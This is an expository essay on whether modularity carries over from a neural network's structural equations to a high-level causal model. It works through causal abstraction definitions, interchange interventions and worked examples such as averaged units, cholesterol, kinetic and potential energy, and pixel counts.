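# Does modularity survive the step from a neural network's computations to a high-level causal model?

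## Modular equations, abstraction maps and the question of what carries over

A neural network computes its output from its input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, applies a simple function to it and passes on the result, called the unit's activation. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and activation, but a large network has billions of them, and reading them explains very little. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for shorter descriptions, made up of a few variables whose meaning a person can grasp and whose causal relations account for what the network does.

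A causal model is a set of variables, each with a structural equation that computes its value from its direct causes. The low-level model is the causal model of the network's activations, and the high-level model is a smaller causal model that researchers offer as its explanation. To test an explanation, researchers intervene on the network by overwriting some activations, then run the rest of the network and compare the result with the explanation's prediction. The conclusions they can draw depend on modularity, which means that intervening on one variable leaves the equations of the others unchanged. The low-level model is modular, but the high-level model may not be, because researchers choose its variables and a poor choice can lose the modularity of the network's own equations.

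### Woodward's two conditions

The philosopher James Woodward gave the standard definition in 2008, and Boone, in *Robustness and Modularity*, explains it with a mousetrap. A system of equations is modular if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Each equation stays correct under some range of interventions on the variables on its right-hand side.
2. For each equation, there is a possible intervention on the left-hand variable that disrupts that equation alone and leaves all the others unchanged.

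In the mousetrap, the initial position of the hammer ($H$) depends on the catch ($C$) and the holding bar ($B$), and the force of the blow ($F$) depends on the hammer's position and the strength of the spring ($S$). With $U$ and $V$ for omitted causes, the equations are

$$H = aC + bB + U, \qquad F = cH + dS + V.$$

Suppose someone pulls the hammer back by hand. The catch and the bar no longer determine its position, so the first equation stops applying. The second goes on describing the force correctly. Now substitute the first equation into the second:

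$$F = acC + bcB + dS + cU + V.$$

The algebra is unchanged, but the causal claim is different, because the new equation has no variable for the hammer and so implies that nobody can move the hammer except through the catch and the bar. Boone argues that at most one of the two versions describes the trap correctly, and that modularity distinguishes them. He also describes how modularity could fail. If pulling back the hammer changed $d$, the effect of the spring, an experimenter could no longer tell the effect of the hammer's position from the effect of the spring.

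Most work on causal models uses hard interventions, which replace one variable's equation with a fixed value. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines them in the usual way, so the equation of every variable outside the intervention stays the same. Every structural causal model therefore meets the second condition by definition. The substantive claim is that the equations still describe the real system after someone intervenes on it. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) lists this among the core assumptions of structural causal models and adds that it is not always feasible to intervene on one mechanism without affecting others.

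### A two-layer network as structural equations

For a neural network the claim holds without any experiment. Write $x_i$ for the inputs, $h_j$ for the hidden activations, $o_k$ for the outputs and $W^{(1)}, W^{(2)}$ for the two weight matrices. Then

$$h_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W^{(1)}_{ij} x_i\Big), \qquad o_k = \sum_j W^{(2)}_{jk} h_j,$$

where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat networks in this way, with one variable per neuron. One of their examples is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

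$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad o = \tfrac12(h_1 + h_2 + h_3).$$

On the input (5, 3), the hidden activations are 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. If we overwrite $h_1$ with 0, the program still computes $h_2$ and $h_3$ from the same inputs with the same weights, and still halves the sum of the three activations, which now gives 4. This satisfies Woodward's second condition, because the intervention changes a stored activation and leaves the weights, which are stored elsewhere, unchanged. The first condition also holds, over the widest possible range, because the output equation is arithmetic and works for any three numbers, including combinations such as $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 7$ that no input produces.

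This guarantee covers only equations, so values can still change. In the example, the output fell from 5 to 4 while its equation stayed the same. In a deeper network, a later unit may respond strongly to an overwritten activation, and may even compensate for the loss, while still computing the same function. A changed response downstream is therefore not evidence that an equation has changed. To show that, an experimenter would have to give a unit the same inputs with and without the intervention elsewhere and get different results.

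The guarantee also covers only activations, not weights. Massidda, Geiger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* that changing a network's weights alters the mechanism that computes a variable rather than fixing the variable at a value. They class such changes as soft interventions, which replace a structural equation with another that need not be constant. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and applies the same weights at every token position, so a feed-forward layer computes $h^{(t)} = f(W x^{(t)})$ for positions $t = 1, \dots, T$. Each position has its own variables in the causal model. In a text of 1,000 tokens, overwriting $h^{(7)}$ replaces the equation at one position, while editing $W$ changes the equations at all 1,000. Woodward's second condition still holds, because it requires only that some intervention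 with an isolated effect be possible. But the weight edit is not that intervention, and its results do not show what setting a single activation would do.

### Two maps and a condition that ties them together

To compare a network with an explanation one needs a dictionary between them, and it has two parts. The abstraction map τ turns a complete state of the low-level model (a value for every variable) into a complete state of the high-level model. The intervention map ω takes a low-level intervention to the high-level intervention that it amounts to. Let $\mathrm{Solve}(M_i)$ be the state that satisfies the equations of model $M$ after intervention $i$ has replaced some of them. The low-level model $M$ and the high-level model $M^*$ commute under $i$ if

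$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(M_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(M^*_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

The left side is the result of intervening in the network and then translating the outcome. The right side is the result of translating the intervention and then working out its effect in the small model. If the two always agree, a person can reason using the small model alone.

The condition goes back to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017). The paper uses probabilistic models, in which variables from outside the model vary at random and each intervention yields a probability distribution over states. A high-level model is an exact transformation of a low-level one if, for every low-level intervention in a stated set, applying τ to the resulting distribution gives the high-level distribution under the intervention's translation by ω. The map ω must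 be surjective, so that every high-level intervention in the model's stated set translates at least one low-level intervention. It must also preserve order, so that if one low-level intervention extends another by fixing further variables, its translation keeps everything the other's translation fixes.

The order requirement prevents a map from swapping intervention and non-intervention. In one of their examples, $X_1$ is random noise, $X_2$ is the exact negative of that noise, and the high-level model keeps the sum $X_1 + X_2$. The sum is always zero without intervention, but it varies when $X_2$ is fixed at zero. A map that ignored order could pair the undisturbed low-level system with a high-level intervention that holds the sum at zero, and pair the low-level intervention with the undisturbed high-level system. The distributions would match in both cases.

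Beckers and Halpern think exact transformation is far too weak, and their counterexamples are convincing. Any two unrelated deterministic models are exact transformations of each other if the only allowed intervention is the empty one, each model gives probability 1 to a single setting of its outside variables, and each τ maps every state to the one state that occurs in the other model. Their first repair, the uniform transformation, requires a match for every probability distribution over the outside variables. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition without probabilities, which requires a function from low-level to high-level outside settings under which the two models commute, setting by setting, for every allowed intervention. This condition is the useful one for a network, which is deterministic once its input is chosen.

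Even so, if ω can be chosen freely, two models can qualify as uniform transformations of each other when they shouldn't. In their example, $X_2$ copies $X_1$ in the first model, and the only allowed interventions set $X_1$. In the second, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are causally unconnected, and the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. Let τ be the identity and let ω match "set $X_1$ to 1" with "set both to 1". Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, though $X_1$ affects $X_2$ only in the first.

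Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ instead of letting the modeller choose it. A low-level intervention leaves open all the states in which the variables it fixes have their assigned values. If τ maps this set of states exactly onto the set that some high-level intervention leaves open, then ω maps the low-level intervention to that high-level one. Otherwise ω is undefined there. In their voting example, 99 voters are divided into three groups of 33, and the high-level model keeps only the number of yes votes in each group. Fixing all 33 votes in a group fixes its total, so this intervention has a high-level counterpart. Fixing only voter 3 to yes leaves the first group's total anywhere from 1 to 33. No high-level intervention corresponds to this, because each one either sets the total to a single value or leaves it free to range from 0 to 33.

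With ω settled, three successively stricter definitions follow.

- A high-level model is a **τ-abstraction** of a low-level one if τ reaches every high-level state, if some map that reaches every high-level outside setting makes the models commute for all allowed interventions, and if the allowed high-level interventions are exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones.
- A **strong abstraction** drops the freedom to choose which interventions to allow. It admits every low-level intervention that has a translation, requires the models to commute on all of them, and requires that the translations cover every possible high-level intervention.
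- A **constructive abstraction** is a strong abstraction in which τ splits into parts: each high-level variable depends on its own separate group of low-level variables, and the model ignores any low-level variables left over.

The clause about covering every high-level intervention matters most for modularity because it implies independent fixability, meaning that each high-level variable can be set to any of its values whatever values the others have. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common form in practice. They also conjectured, without proof, that every strong abstraction is constructive, given some minor technical conditions. For practical reasons to do with the experiments, Geiger and colleagues use a looser version of constructive abstraction, in which the maps from groups of neurons to high-level values may be undefined for some activations.

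### Interchange interventions and their accuracy

Researchers cannot test every value of every activation, and most values would have no meaning in the high-level model, so they usually use an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. They run the network on a source input and record the activations of a chosen group of units. Then they run it on a base input, overwrite the same units with the recorded values and let the remaining layers compute the output. They also run the high-level model on the base input, with the corresponding variable set to the value it has on the source input, to get a predicted output.

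Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model has two intermediate variables, $Y_1$ for whether the first pair matches and $Y_2$ for whether the second pair matches, and an output that is True when the two are equal. For the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), $Y_1$ is true and $Y_2$ is false, so the answer is False. For the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), $Y_1$ is false. Copying $Y_1$ from source to base makes both variables false, so the high-level model's output flips to True. If four particular neurons carry $Y_1$, copying their activations from source to base should flip the network's answer too.

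The share of such predictions that come true is the interchange intervention accuracy. For a low-level model $L$, a high-level model $H$ and a probability distribution $P$ over the interventions that have a translation, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathrm{out}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i))\big) = \mathrm{out}\big(\mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)\big]\Big],$$

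where $\mathrm{out}$ picks the output variable from a state and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If base and source are always the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy: how often the network's answer matches the high-level model's answer.

Three shapes in four slots give 81 inputs. There are therefore 6,561 combinations of a base and a source for an intervention on one intermediate variable, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for an intervention on both. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of their demonstration network by hand so that the commuting condition holds for all of these combinations, and checked it in code. Training a network does not guarantee that the condition holds, and even a perfect score for a trained network is a weaker result, because the score compares only outputs and covers only activations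 that some input produces. The experimenter also has to label each pattern of activations with the high-level value that goes with the same input. Geiger and colleagues mention that if two inputs produce the same pattern but require different high-level values, the label is not well defined and the abstraction fails.

### From commuting to modularity

The connection between commuting and modularity can be derived in a few steps if the high-level model is acyclic, meaning that no variable influences itself through a loop. The assumptions are that the network's input is held constant, that every high-level intervention has at least one low-level counterpart, and that the two models commute for every high-level intervention.

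Suppose a high-level variable $Y$ has equation $F_Y$, and let $w$ be any setting of all the other high-level variables. Some low-level intervention $i$ translates to "set the others to $w$". Under this intervention, only $Y$'s equation is still in force in the high-level model, so $Y$ takes the value $F_Y(w)$. Because the models commute, running the network under $i$ and reading off $Y$ through τ also gives $F_Y(w)$. Repeating this for every $w$ gives all of $F_Y$ from the network's behaviour, so the modeller has no choice about $F_Y$.

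If we intervene on only some of the other variables and let the rest run, commutation again implies that the network's state, mapped through τ, solves the high-level equations still in force. So $Y$ equals $F_Y$ of the values the other variables now have, with the same $F_Y$ as before. Setting other variables has not changed the relation between $Y$ and its causes, which is Woodward's second condition. This condition was only a convention of the notation before, but it is now a fact about the network. His first condition also holds, because the equation has held for every setting of the variables on its right-hand side.

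Conversely, the models commute if every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart, different counterparts of the same intervention have the same high-level effect, and the equations of variables not intervened on stay the same. When the variables are ordered so that causes come before effects, each one either has the value the intervention gave it or follows by an unchanged equation from variables already matched, so the entire state matches. The argument fails if there are loops, because equations with loops can have several solutions or none.

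All of this depends on the word "every". If the set of interventions is small, a high-level equation is tested only in the states that those interventions reach. Massidda and colleagues give an example with integers at the low level and their parity at the high level, where true means even and false means odd. The low-level equations never make $X_1$ and $X_2$ both odd. A low-level change that sets $X_3$ to $X_1 + X_2$ then has two equally good translations, one that makes $Y_3$ true when $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are equal and one that makes it true when both are true. These differ only if $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are both false, which never happens. Massidda and colleagues therefore require agreement equation by equation at every low-level state, including states the system never reaches.

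A high-level model can match a network's output on every ordinary input and still fail under intervention. Geiger and colleagues simplify a network that finds the larger of two numbers to a high-level model, which they present as a constructive abstraction. The model has one intermediate variable $B$, which is 1 if $x_1 \geq x_2$ and 0 otherwise, and the output equation $O = B x_1 + (1 - B) x_2$. It gives the right answer on every pair of positive inputs. But with (5, 3) as the base and (3, 5) as the source, copying over $h_1$ and $h_2$, the neurons that are supposed to carry $B$, sets them to 0 and 2. The network then outputs $\tfrac12(0 + 2 + 8) = 5$, while the high-level model has $B = 0$ and predicts 3. These two inputs give four combinations of base and source, and the high-level model predicts the network's output correctly only in the two where base and source are the same. Ordinary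 accuracy is 100% but interchange intervention accuracy is 50%, so the claim of abstraction fails under interventions on $B$.

The earlier model fails because the network uses the size of the gap between the two numbers, not which one is larger. A better high-level model has $D = h_1 + h_2$ and $S = h_3$, with equations $D = |x_1 - x_2|$, $S = x_1 + x_2$ and $O = \tfrac12(D + S)$. As long as an experimenter sets $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, only their sum affects the output, and the model's prediction is always right, even for $D = 10$ and $S = 8$, which no two positive numbers produce. The same network thus has one high-level description that is modular and another that only fits its inputs and outputs.

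### Three questions for a proposed explanation

The backward half of the derivation used three assumptions. Any one of them can fail while the others hold, and each gives us a question to ask about a high-level model.

Independent fixability means that an experimenter can set each variable on its own. If some combination of high-level values has no low-level counterpart, no experiment can test what the high-level equations imply for that combination.

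An intervention on a high-level variable is an ambiguous manipulation if its effect depends on which low-level change brings it about. Rubenstein and colleagues cite a medical case. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol, which have opposite effects on heart disease, and trials that raised the total through different diets reached contradictory results. The variable $B$ is ambiguous in the same way. On the input (5, 3), setting $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 0 and 2 gives an output of 5, and setting them to 0 and 6 gives 7, though $B$ is 0 both times.

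**Do the other equations stay the same?** The experimenter sets one high-level variable and checks whether another still depends on its own causes as it did before. The answer is "no" only if the same values of those causes now give a different result, since a different result alone could mean that the causes have changed.

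## The average of a group of units

One of the simplest ways to shrink a network is to replace a group of units with their average. Rubenstein and colleagues mention that a modeller might replace the brain's 100 billion neurons with the average activity of each functional region. An average can always be computed, but intervening on it does not always have a predictable result. Rubenstein and colleagues also give a linear example in which the result is predictable, and Beckers and Halpern restate that example in their own framework.

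### Equal column sums

The low-level model has $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs. An outside variable $U_j$ sets each input, and another, $V_i$, adds noise to each output:

$$X_j = U_j, \qquad Y_i = \sum_{j=1}^n a_{ij} X_j + V_i.$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, so column $j$ of the matrix $A$ lists what input $j$ contributes to each output. The high-level model keeps only the two averages, $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$. Averaging the output equations gives

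$$\bar Y = \frac1m \sum_{j=1}^n c_j X_j + \bar V, \qquad c_j = \sum_{i=1}^m a_{ij}.$$

If every column has the same sum $a$, we can take $a$ outside the summation. What remains is the sum of the inputs, which is $n \bar X$, so

$$\bar Y = \frac{an}{m}\,\bar X + \bar V.$$

The individual inputs no longer appear. (Rubenstein and colleagues mistakenly print the slope as $a/m$; Beckers and Halpern give the correct $an/m$.) The two models commute whether an experimenter sets all the inputs, all the outputs, both or neither.

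Two small networks without noise show what the condition does. Both have $Y_1 = X_1 + 3X_2$. The first has $Y_2 = 2X_1$, so its columns are (1, 2) and (3, 0), and both sum to 3. The second has $Y_2 = 2X_1 + X_2$, and its columns sum to 3 and 4. Here are three ways of setting the average input to 1:

| Inputs | First network: outputs | First network: average | Second network: outputs | Second network: average |
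|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 4) | 3 | (2, 4) | 3 |
| (1, 1) | (4, 2) | 3 | (4, 3) | 3.5 |
| (0, 2) | (6, 0) | 3 | (6, 2) | 4 |

In the first network, "set the average input to 1" has one effect on the average output, and the slope is 3, which matches the formula. In the second, the effect depends on which inputs produce that average, so the manipulation is ambiguous. More extreme inputs widen the spread of possible outputs. For example, the inputs (−10, 12) also average 1, and they give an average output of 9.

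Equal column sums are necessary as well as sufficient. Lowering input $j$ by 1 and raising input $k$ by 1 leaves $\bar X$ unchanged and changes $\bar Y$ by $(c_k - c_j)/m$, which is zero only if the two columns have the same sum.

The condition also depends on which outputs the high-level model keeps. In the first network, $Y_1$ takes the values 2, 4 and 6 in the three rows. If a later unit receives only $Y_1$, the average input no longer determines what that unit receives. A modeller who averages a deep network layer by layer therefore has to check the weights at every step.

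With ReLU units, which are nonlinear, equal column sums guarantee a usable average only over a range of inputs in which no unit switches on or off. Take $Y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(X_1 - X_2)$ and $Y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2X_2)$, whose weight columns both sum to 1. The inputs (2, 0) give outputs (2, 0), with an average of 1. Without the ReLU, the inputs (0, 2) would give (−2, 4), also with an average of 1. The ReLU changes the −2 to 0, which raises the average to 2.

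### Total cholesterol and calories

Total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL, fails for the same reason as the second network. LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Heart disease is the only output, so each column of $A$ contains a single weight. The two weights have opposite signs, so the column sums cannot be equal.

Suppose each unit of LDL adds one point to a risk score and each unit of HDL removes one. A diet that adds 20 units of LDL raises the score by 20 points, one that adds 20 units of HDL lowers it by 20, and one that adds 10 units of each leaves it unchanged. All three diets raise total cholesterol by 20 units. Sound trials of these diets could therefore give different estimates of "the effect of total cholesterol", because total cholesterol has no single effect on the score.

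Rubenstein and colleagues take the cholesterol example from a 2004 article by Spirtes and Scheines on ambiguous manipulations. They suggest that manipulations become ambiguous when a modeller applies an inexact transformation to the true causal model. On this view, the ambiguity comes from the choice of variable, so more data on total cholesterol would not have removed it.

A weighted sum can have the same problem. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) imagine a study of how restaurant dishes affect body mass index, in which a food scientist replaces the grams of carbohydrate ($C$), fat ($F$) and protein ($P$) with calories, $Z = 4C + 9F + 4P$. Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat each contain 36 calories. Calories are a good causal variable for this study only if these two amounts, and any two dishes with equal calories, have the same effect on body mass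 index.

### One voter in a group of 33

In Beckers and Halpern's voting example, every yes vote counts the same, so a group's total has an unambiguous effect on the result. A campaign can air any combination of two advertisements, and all members of a group respond to them with the same probabilities. The high-level model keeps the advertisements, the three group totals and the winner. Interventions on single voters cause the difficulty. Beckers and Halpern first allow interventions only on the advertisements, and they stress that excluding those on single voters is critical.

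Suppose that after an advertisement each of the 33 voters in the first group votes yes with probability ½, so the expected total is 16.5. If someone fixes voter 3 to yes, the total becomes one plus the votes of the other 32, with an expected value of 17. This changes the total's equation without fixing its value, which still depends on the advertisements. It is therefore a soft intervention on the group total, so it has no high-level counterpart. It can still change the result of the vote. If the groups cast 20, 15 and 14 yes votes, the proposition fails with 49 of 99, and changing one no vote to yes makes it pass.

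Overwriting one neuron in an averaged group has the same consequence. In the first of the two small networks, $\bar Y = 3 \bar X$. Fixing $Y_1$ at 0 and leaving $Y_2$ alone makes the average output $Y_2/2$, which equals $X_1$. The inputs (2, 0) then give 2 and the inputs (0, 2) give 0, although both average 1, so the average input no longer determines the average output. An experimenter who edits single neurons therefore can't use the averaged model to predict the results, even when the column sums are equal. Overwriting all the neurons in the group at once avoids the problem.

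### Changing the variable or restricting the interventions

The most direct repair is to split the variable. For heart disease, this means using separate variables for LDL and HDL, as Rubenstein and colleagues recommend. In a linear network, a modeller can use fewer variables by grouping all inputs with the same column sum. Four inputs with column sums 3, 3, 4 and 4 need two averages instead of four variables.

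A modeller can also keep one variable and change its weights. For the second small network, let $X^* = (3X_1 + 4X_2)/7$, so that each input is weighted in proportion to its column sum. Then $\bar Y = 3.5\,X^*$ for all inputs, and setting $X^*$ to a given value has the same effect on the average output however the experimenter sets the inputs. But these weights are specific to the average output. A high-level model that also keeps $Y_1$ needs the combination $X_1 + 3X_2$ as well, and these two combinations determine both inputs, so the model is no simpler than the network. $X^*$ is also harder to interpret than average activity, because it has little meaning beyond "whatever moves the average output".

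The other repair keeps the plain average and limits how an experimenter may set it. If the experimenter may only give both inputs the same value $x$, the average output in the second network is always $3.5x$. Likewise, the cholesterol trials would have given consistent results if they had all used the same diet. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that all their exact transformations depend on the chosen set of interventions and would become inexact with a larger set.

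This restriction does not guarantee a consistent high-level equation. Suppose the second network is running undisturbed on the inputs (2, 0), so the average input is 1, and the average output is 3. The experimenter now sets the average input to 1, the value it already has, in the permitted way. This changes the inputs to (1, 1) and the average output to 3.5. No high-level equation can give both results for the same average input and the same outside conditions. The modeller must therefore restrict the undisturbed inputs too, or give up describing the undisturbed network.

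### Averaging over the ways of setting it

Xia and Bareinboim state the requirement behind all these cases as the abstract invariance condition. Take any two low-level states $v$ and $v'$ that τ maps to the same high-level state. For every group $C$ of low-level variables and every outside setting $u$, the condition requires

$$\tau_C\big(f_C(v, u)\big) = \tau_C\big(f_C(v', u)\big),$$

where $f_C$ computes the variables in the group from their direct causes and $\tau_C$ turns the result into a high-level value. In plain words, a modeller may merge two low-level values only if they have the same effects further on, as far as the high-level model can register them. The first small network meets the condition and the second does not.

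Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, argue that researchers usually assume this condition and can rarely check it, because they seldom know the true low-level model. Compressing data discards information, and the condition fails if any later equation uses the discarded part. Researchers who study neural networks are better placed because they have all the low-level equations, but there are still far too many states to check one by one.

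The 2025 paper offers a way to keep a variable that violates the condition. It treats a high-level intervention as a probability distribution over all the low-level settings that τ maps to the chosen value, instead of as a single setting. In the paper's example, two insurance companies ($Z$) offer three plans ($X$), and the plan affects whether the insurer approves a claim ($Y$). Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. The probability of approval is 0.9 under plans 1 and 3 but 0.1 under plan 2. A data scientist who records only "cheap" or "expensive" therefore groups plan 1 with plan 2, even though plan 1 is far more likely to get a claim approved.

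Xia and Bareinboim weight each merged value by how often it occurs given the direct causes of the variable:

$$P(\text{use plan } x) = P\big(x \mid \text{plan is cheap},\, Z = z\big).$$

The first company sells plan 1 to 40% of its customers and plan 2 to 10%, so 80% of its customers on cheap plans have plan 1 and 20% have plan 2. Forcing one of its customers onto a cheap plan then gives an approval probability of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$. The second company has the reverse mix, so the probability there is 0.26.

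To build the high-level model, they split the plan into a part the model keeps (whether it is cheap or expensive) and a part it hides (which cheap plan it is), and they move the hidden part to the outside variables. They prove that this model agrees with the low-level one on every observational, interventional and counterfactual question stated in high-level variables, provided that each intervention stands for the mixture above.

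This requires extra causal structure. In the low-level model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the high-level model, it also affects approval directly, because it carries information about which cheap plan the customer has, so Xia and Bareinboim have to add an arrow from $Z$ to $Y$. They give similar rules for other arrangements. For example, if a lossy variable has two effects, both depend on the hidden part, so fixing the variable's high-level value can still leave them correlated.

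Averaging also makes the high-level model less modular, because the 0.74 depends on the first company's sales as well as on how insurers treat claims. If that company began to sell plans 1 and 2 in the opposite proportions, the figure would fall to 0.26, even if no plan's approval rule changed. The high-level equation for $Y$ stays the same under hard interventions on $X$, but it changes when the mechanism that normally produces $X$ changes. Similarly, in the second small network, "Set the average input to 1" has an expected effect of 3.5 if (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally likely, and 3.25 if (2, 0) is three times as likely. Interchange interventions with randomly chosen source inputs also draw from a mixture of this kind, so a different collection of source texts can give a different measured effect for the same high-level variable.

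Xia and Bareinboim tested the added arrow on coloured images of handwritten digits. The digit influences the image, the image determines a colour label, and the high-level model reduces the image to one binary variable, light or dark. They trained three neural causal models to estimate how shade affects the label for a given digit. The model without the added arrow never estimated this effect correctly. With the arrow, the error fell as the sample grew and stayed below that of the third model, which was trained on the full images. This was a small artificial task in which the experimenters knew the causal graph, so it supports the theory but doesn't show how well the method would work on the inside of a large network.

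### When the equations pass through a few factors

All these repairs start from a summary that someone has already proposed. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) look for systems in which a summary must exist, and for ways to learn it from low-level data alone. Their condition is that the causal graph's matrix, which has a 1 wherever one variable directly affects another, has low Boolean rank. This means that a small number of factors can account for all the 1s, so that variable $i$ directly affects variable $j$ exactly when $i$ feeds into some factor that feeds into $j$. For instance, if each of three units affects each of three others, the graph has nine arrows, and a single factor between the two groups accounts for them all.

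Saulus and colleagues prove that if the system's equations run through such factors and noise enters only the low-level variables, the causal model over the factors is a uniform transformation of the low-level model. Each low-level variable responds to the others only through the values of the factors, so two settings that give the factors the same values have the same effects. They also show when data can identify the factors, up to simple changes of scale or labelling. This result requires what they call the anchor assumption, which is roughly that every factor has some low-level variables that influence only that factor and some that only that factor influences. These variables don't have to be known in advance. Unlike a constructive abstraction, the method allows one low-level variable to belong to several factors.

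The graph alone does not guarantee a useful summary. In the second small network, both inputs affect both outputs, so the arrows have Boolean rank 1 and one factor can account for them. But $X_1 + 3X_2$ and $2X_1 + X_2$ together determine both inputs, so that factor would have to contain the whole pair $(X_1, X_2)$, and the plain average would still be ambiguous. A uniform transformation also covers only a stated set of interventions, so the theorem does not establish whether an experimenter can set every factor independently of the others.

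## Energy and pixel counts: high-level variables that share low-level parts

High-level variables can share low-level parts, as the factors of Saulus and colleagues may, and this overlap can break modularity even if the low-level model is very simple. Beckers and Halpern give three examples in which no low-level variable affects any other, so each can be set without changing the rest. The high-level model in each example has two variables with no arrow between them, which implies that setting one leaves the other unchanged. That is false in all three examples, but the reasons and the repairs differ.

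### Two energies that depend on one mass

The low-level model describes an object above the ground by its speed $V$, height $H$ and mass $M$. The high-level model keeps only the object's kinetic and potential energy:

$$K = \tfrac12 M V^2, \qquad P = 9.81\,M H.$$

There are two simple ways to double the kinetic energy of a 1 kg object that moves at 2 m/s at a height of 1 m:

| | Speed (m/s) | Height (m) | Mass (kg) | Kinetic energy (J) | Potential energy (J) |
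|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9.81 |
| Faster | 2.83 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9.81 |
| Heavier | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 19.62 |

Setting the kinetic energy to 4 is therefore ambiguous. The potential energy stays the same if the object speeds up but doubles if it gets heavier. Mass affects both energies, and the high-level model leaves it out. A neuron that contributes to two features of a network can link them in the same way.

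Setting the speed to 2.83 and the mass to 1 fixes $K$ at 4 and leaves $P$ free, because the height can still be anything. Setting both to 2 does the same. Under Beckers and Halpern's rule for deriving ω from τ, ω therefore translates both changes as "set $K$ to 4", so no high-level equation for $P$ can match both results.

Another fault appears when an experimenter sets the mass to 2 and fixes nothing else. Suitable speeds and heights can still produce any pair of energies, so every high-level state remains possible, as it does under the empty intervention. ω therefore translates setting the mass as no intervention, yet for the object in the table it doubles both energies. The mismatch arises because ω depends on which states are possible across all speeds and heights, whereas an actual object has one speed and one height. Beckers and Halpern use this case to prove that the high-level model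 is not a strong abstraction. If speed, height and mass all start at 1, setting the mass to $m$ gives energies of $0.5m$ and $9.81m$, and the high-level model, with no intervention, would have to predict these values for every $m$ at once.

### Pixel counts that limit each other

The next example is a grid of 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white. The high-level model has two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half ($U$) and in the left half ($L$), and each can be anything from 0 to 5,000. The two halves share the top-left quarter of the grid. Write $A$ for the number of black pixels in that quarter, $B$ for the number in the top-right quarter and $C$ for the number in the bottom-left quarter. Then

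$$U = A + B, \qquad L = A + C, \qquad U - L = B - C.$$

Since $B$ and $C$ lie between 0 and 2,500, the two counts can differ by at most 2,500. For example, if the upper half is entirely black, at least 2,500 pixels in the left half are black.

The shared quarter makes "raise $U$" ambiguous, just as the shared mass made "raise the kinetic energy" ambiguous. On an all-white grid, blackening 100 pixels in the top-right quarter leaves $L$ at 0, while blackening 100 in the top-left quarter raises it to 100. The limit on the difference between $U$ and $L$ adds a problem that the energies do not have. An experimenter can always change the kinetic energy without affecting the potential energy by changing the speed. But on the all-white grid, $U$ can rise only to 2,500 without affecting $L$. If $U$ is 3,000, at least 500 of the black pixels must lie in the shared quarter, so $L$ must be at least 500.

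No low-level intervention translates to setting $U$ alone. To fix $U$, an experimenter has to set all 5,000 pixels in the upper half, because any pixel left out could still change the count. Setting them also fixes $A$, which leaves $L$ only 2,501 of its 5,001 possible values. This holds even for $U = 2{,}500$, although that value is compatible with every value of $L$.

### Two OR variables with a common input

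In the last example, the low-level variables $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each 0 or 1, and the high-level variables are

$$Y_1 = X_1 \lor X_3, \qquad Y_2 = X_2 \lor X_3,$$

where $\lor$ (OR) gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. All four combinations of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are possible, and every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart. For example, setting $X_1$ to 1 sets $Y_1$ to 1 and leaves $Y_2$ open.

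The two models still do not commute. Beckers and Halpern prove this by setting $X_3$ to 0. All four combinations remain possible, so ω translates the change as no intervention. But suppose each input is independently 1 with probability ½. Then $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are both 0 with probability 1/8 in the undisturbed system and 1/4 when $X_3$ is 0, and the high-level model cannot give both answers for the same empty intervention. (Beckers and Halpern list only one low-level intervention without a translation, which sets $X_1$ and $X_2$ both to 0. Setting just one of them to 0 has no translation either. With $X_1$ at 0, for instance, $Y_1$ can be 1 only if $X_3$ is 1, and then $Y_2$ is 1 as well.)

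The shared input $X_3$ causes a separate failure. Suppose only $X_3$ is 1, so that $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are both 1. The only way to set $Y_1$ to 0 is to set both of its inputs to 0, which also changes $Y_2$ to 0. The high-level model has no arrow from $Y_1$ to $Y_2$, so it wrongly predicts that $Y_2$ stays at 1.

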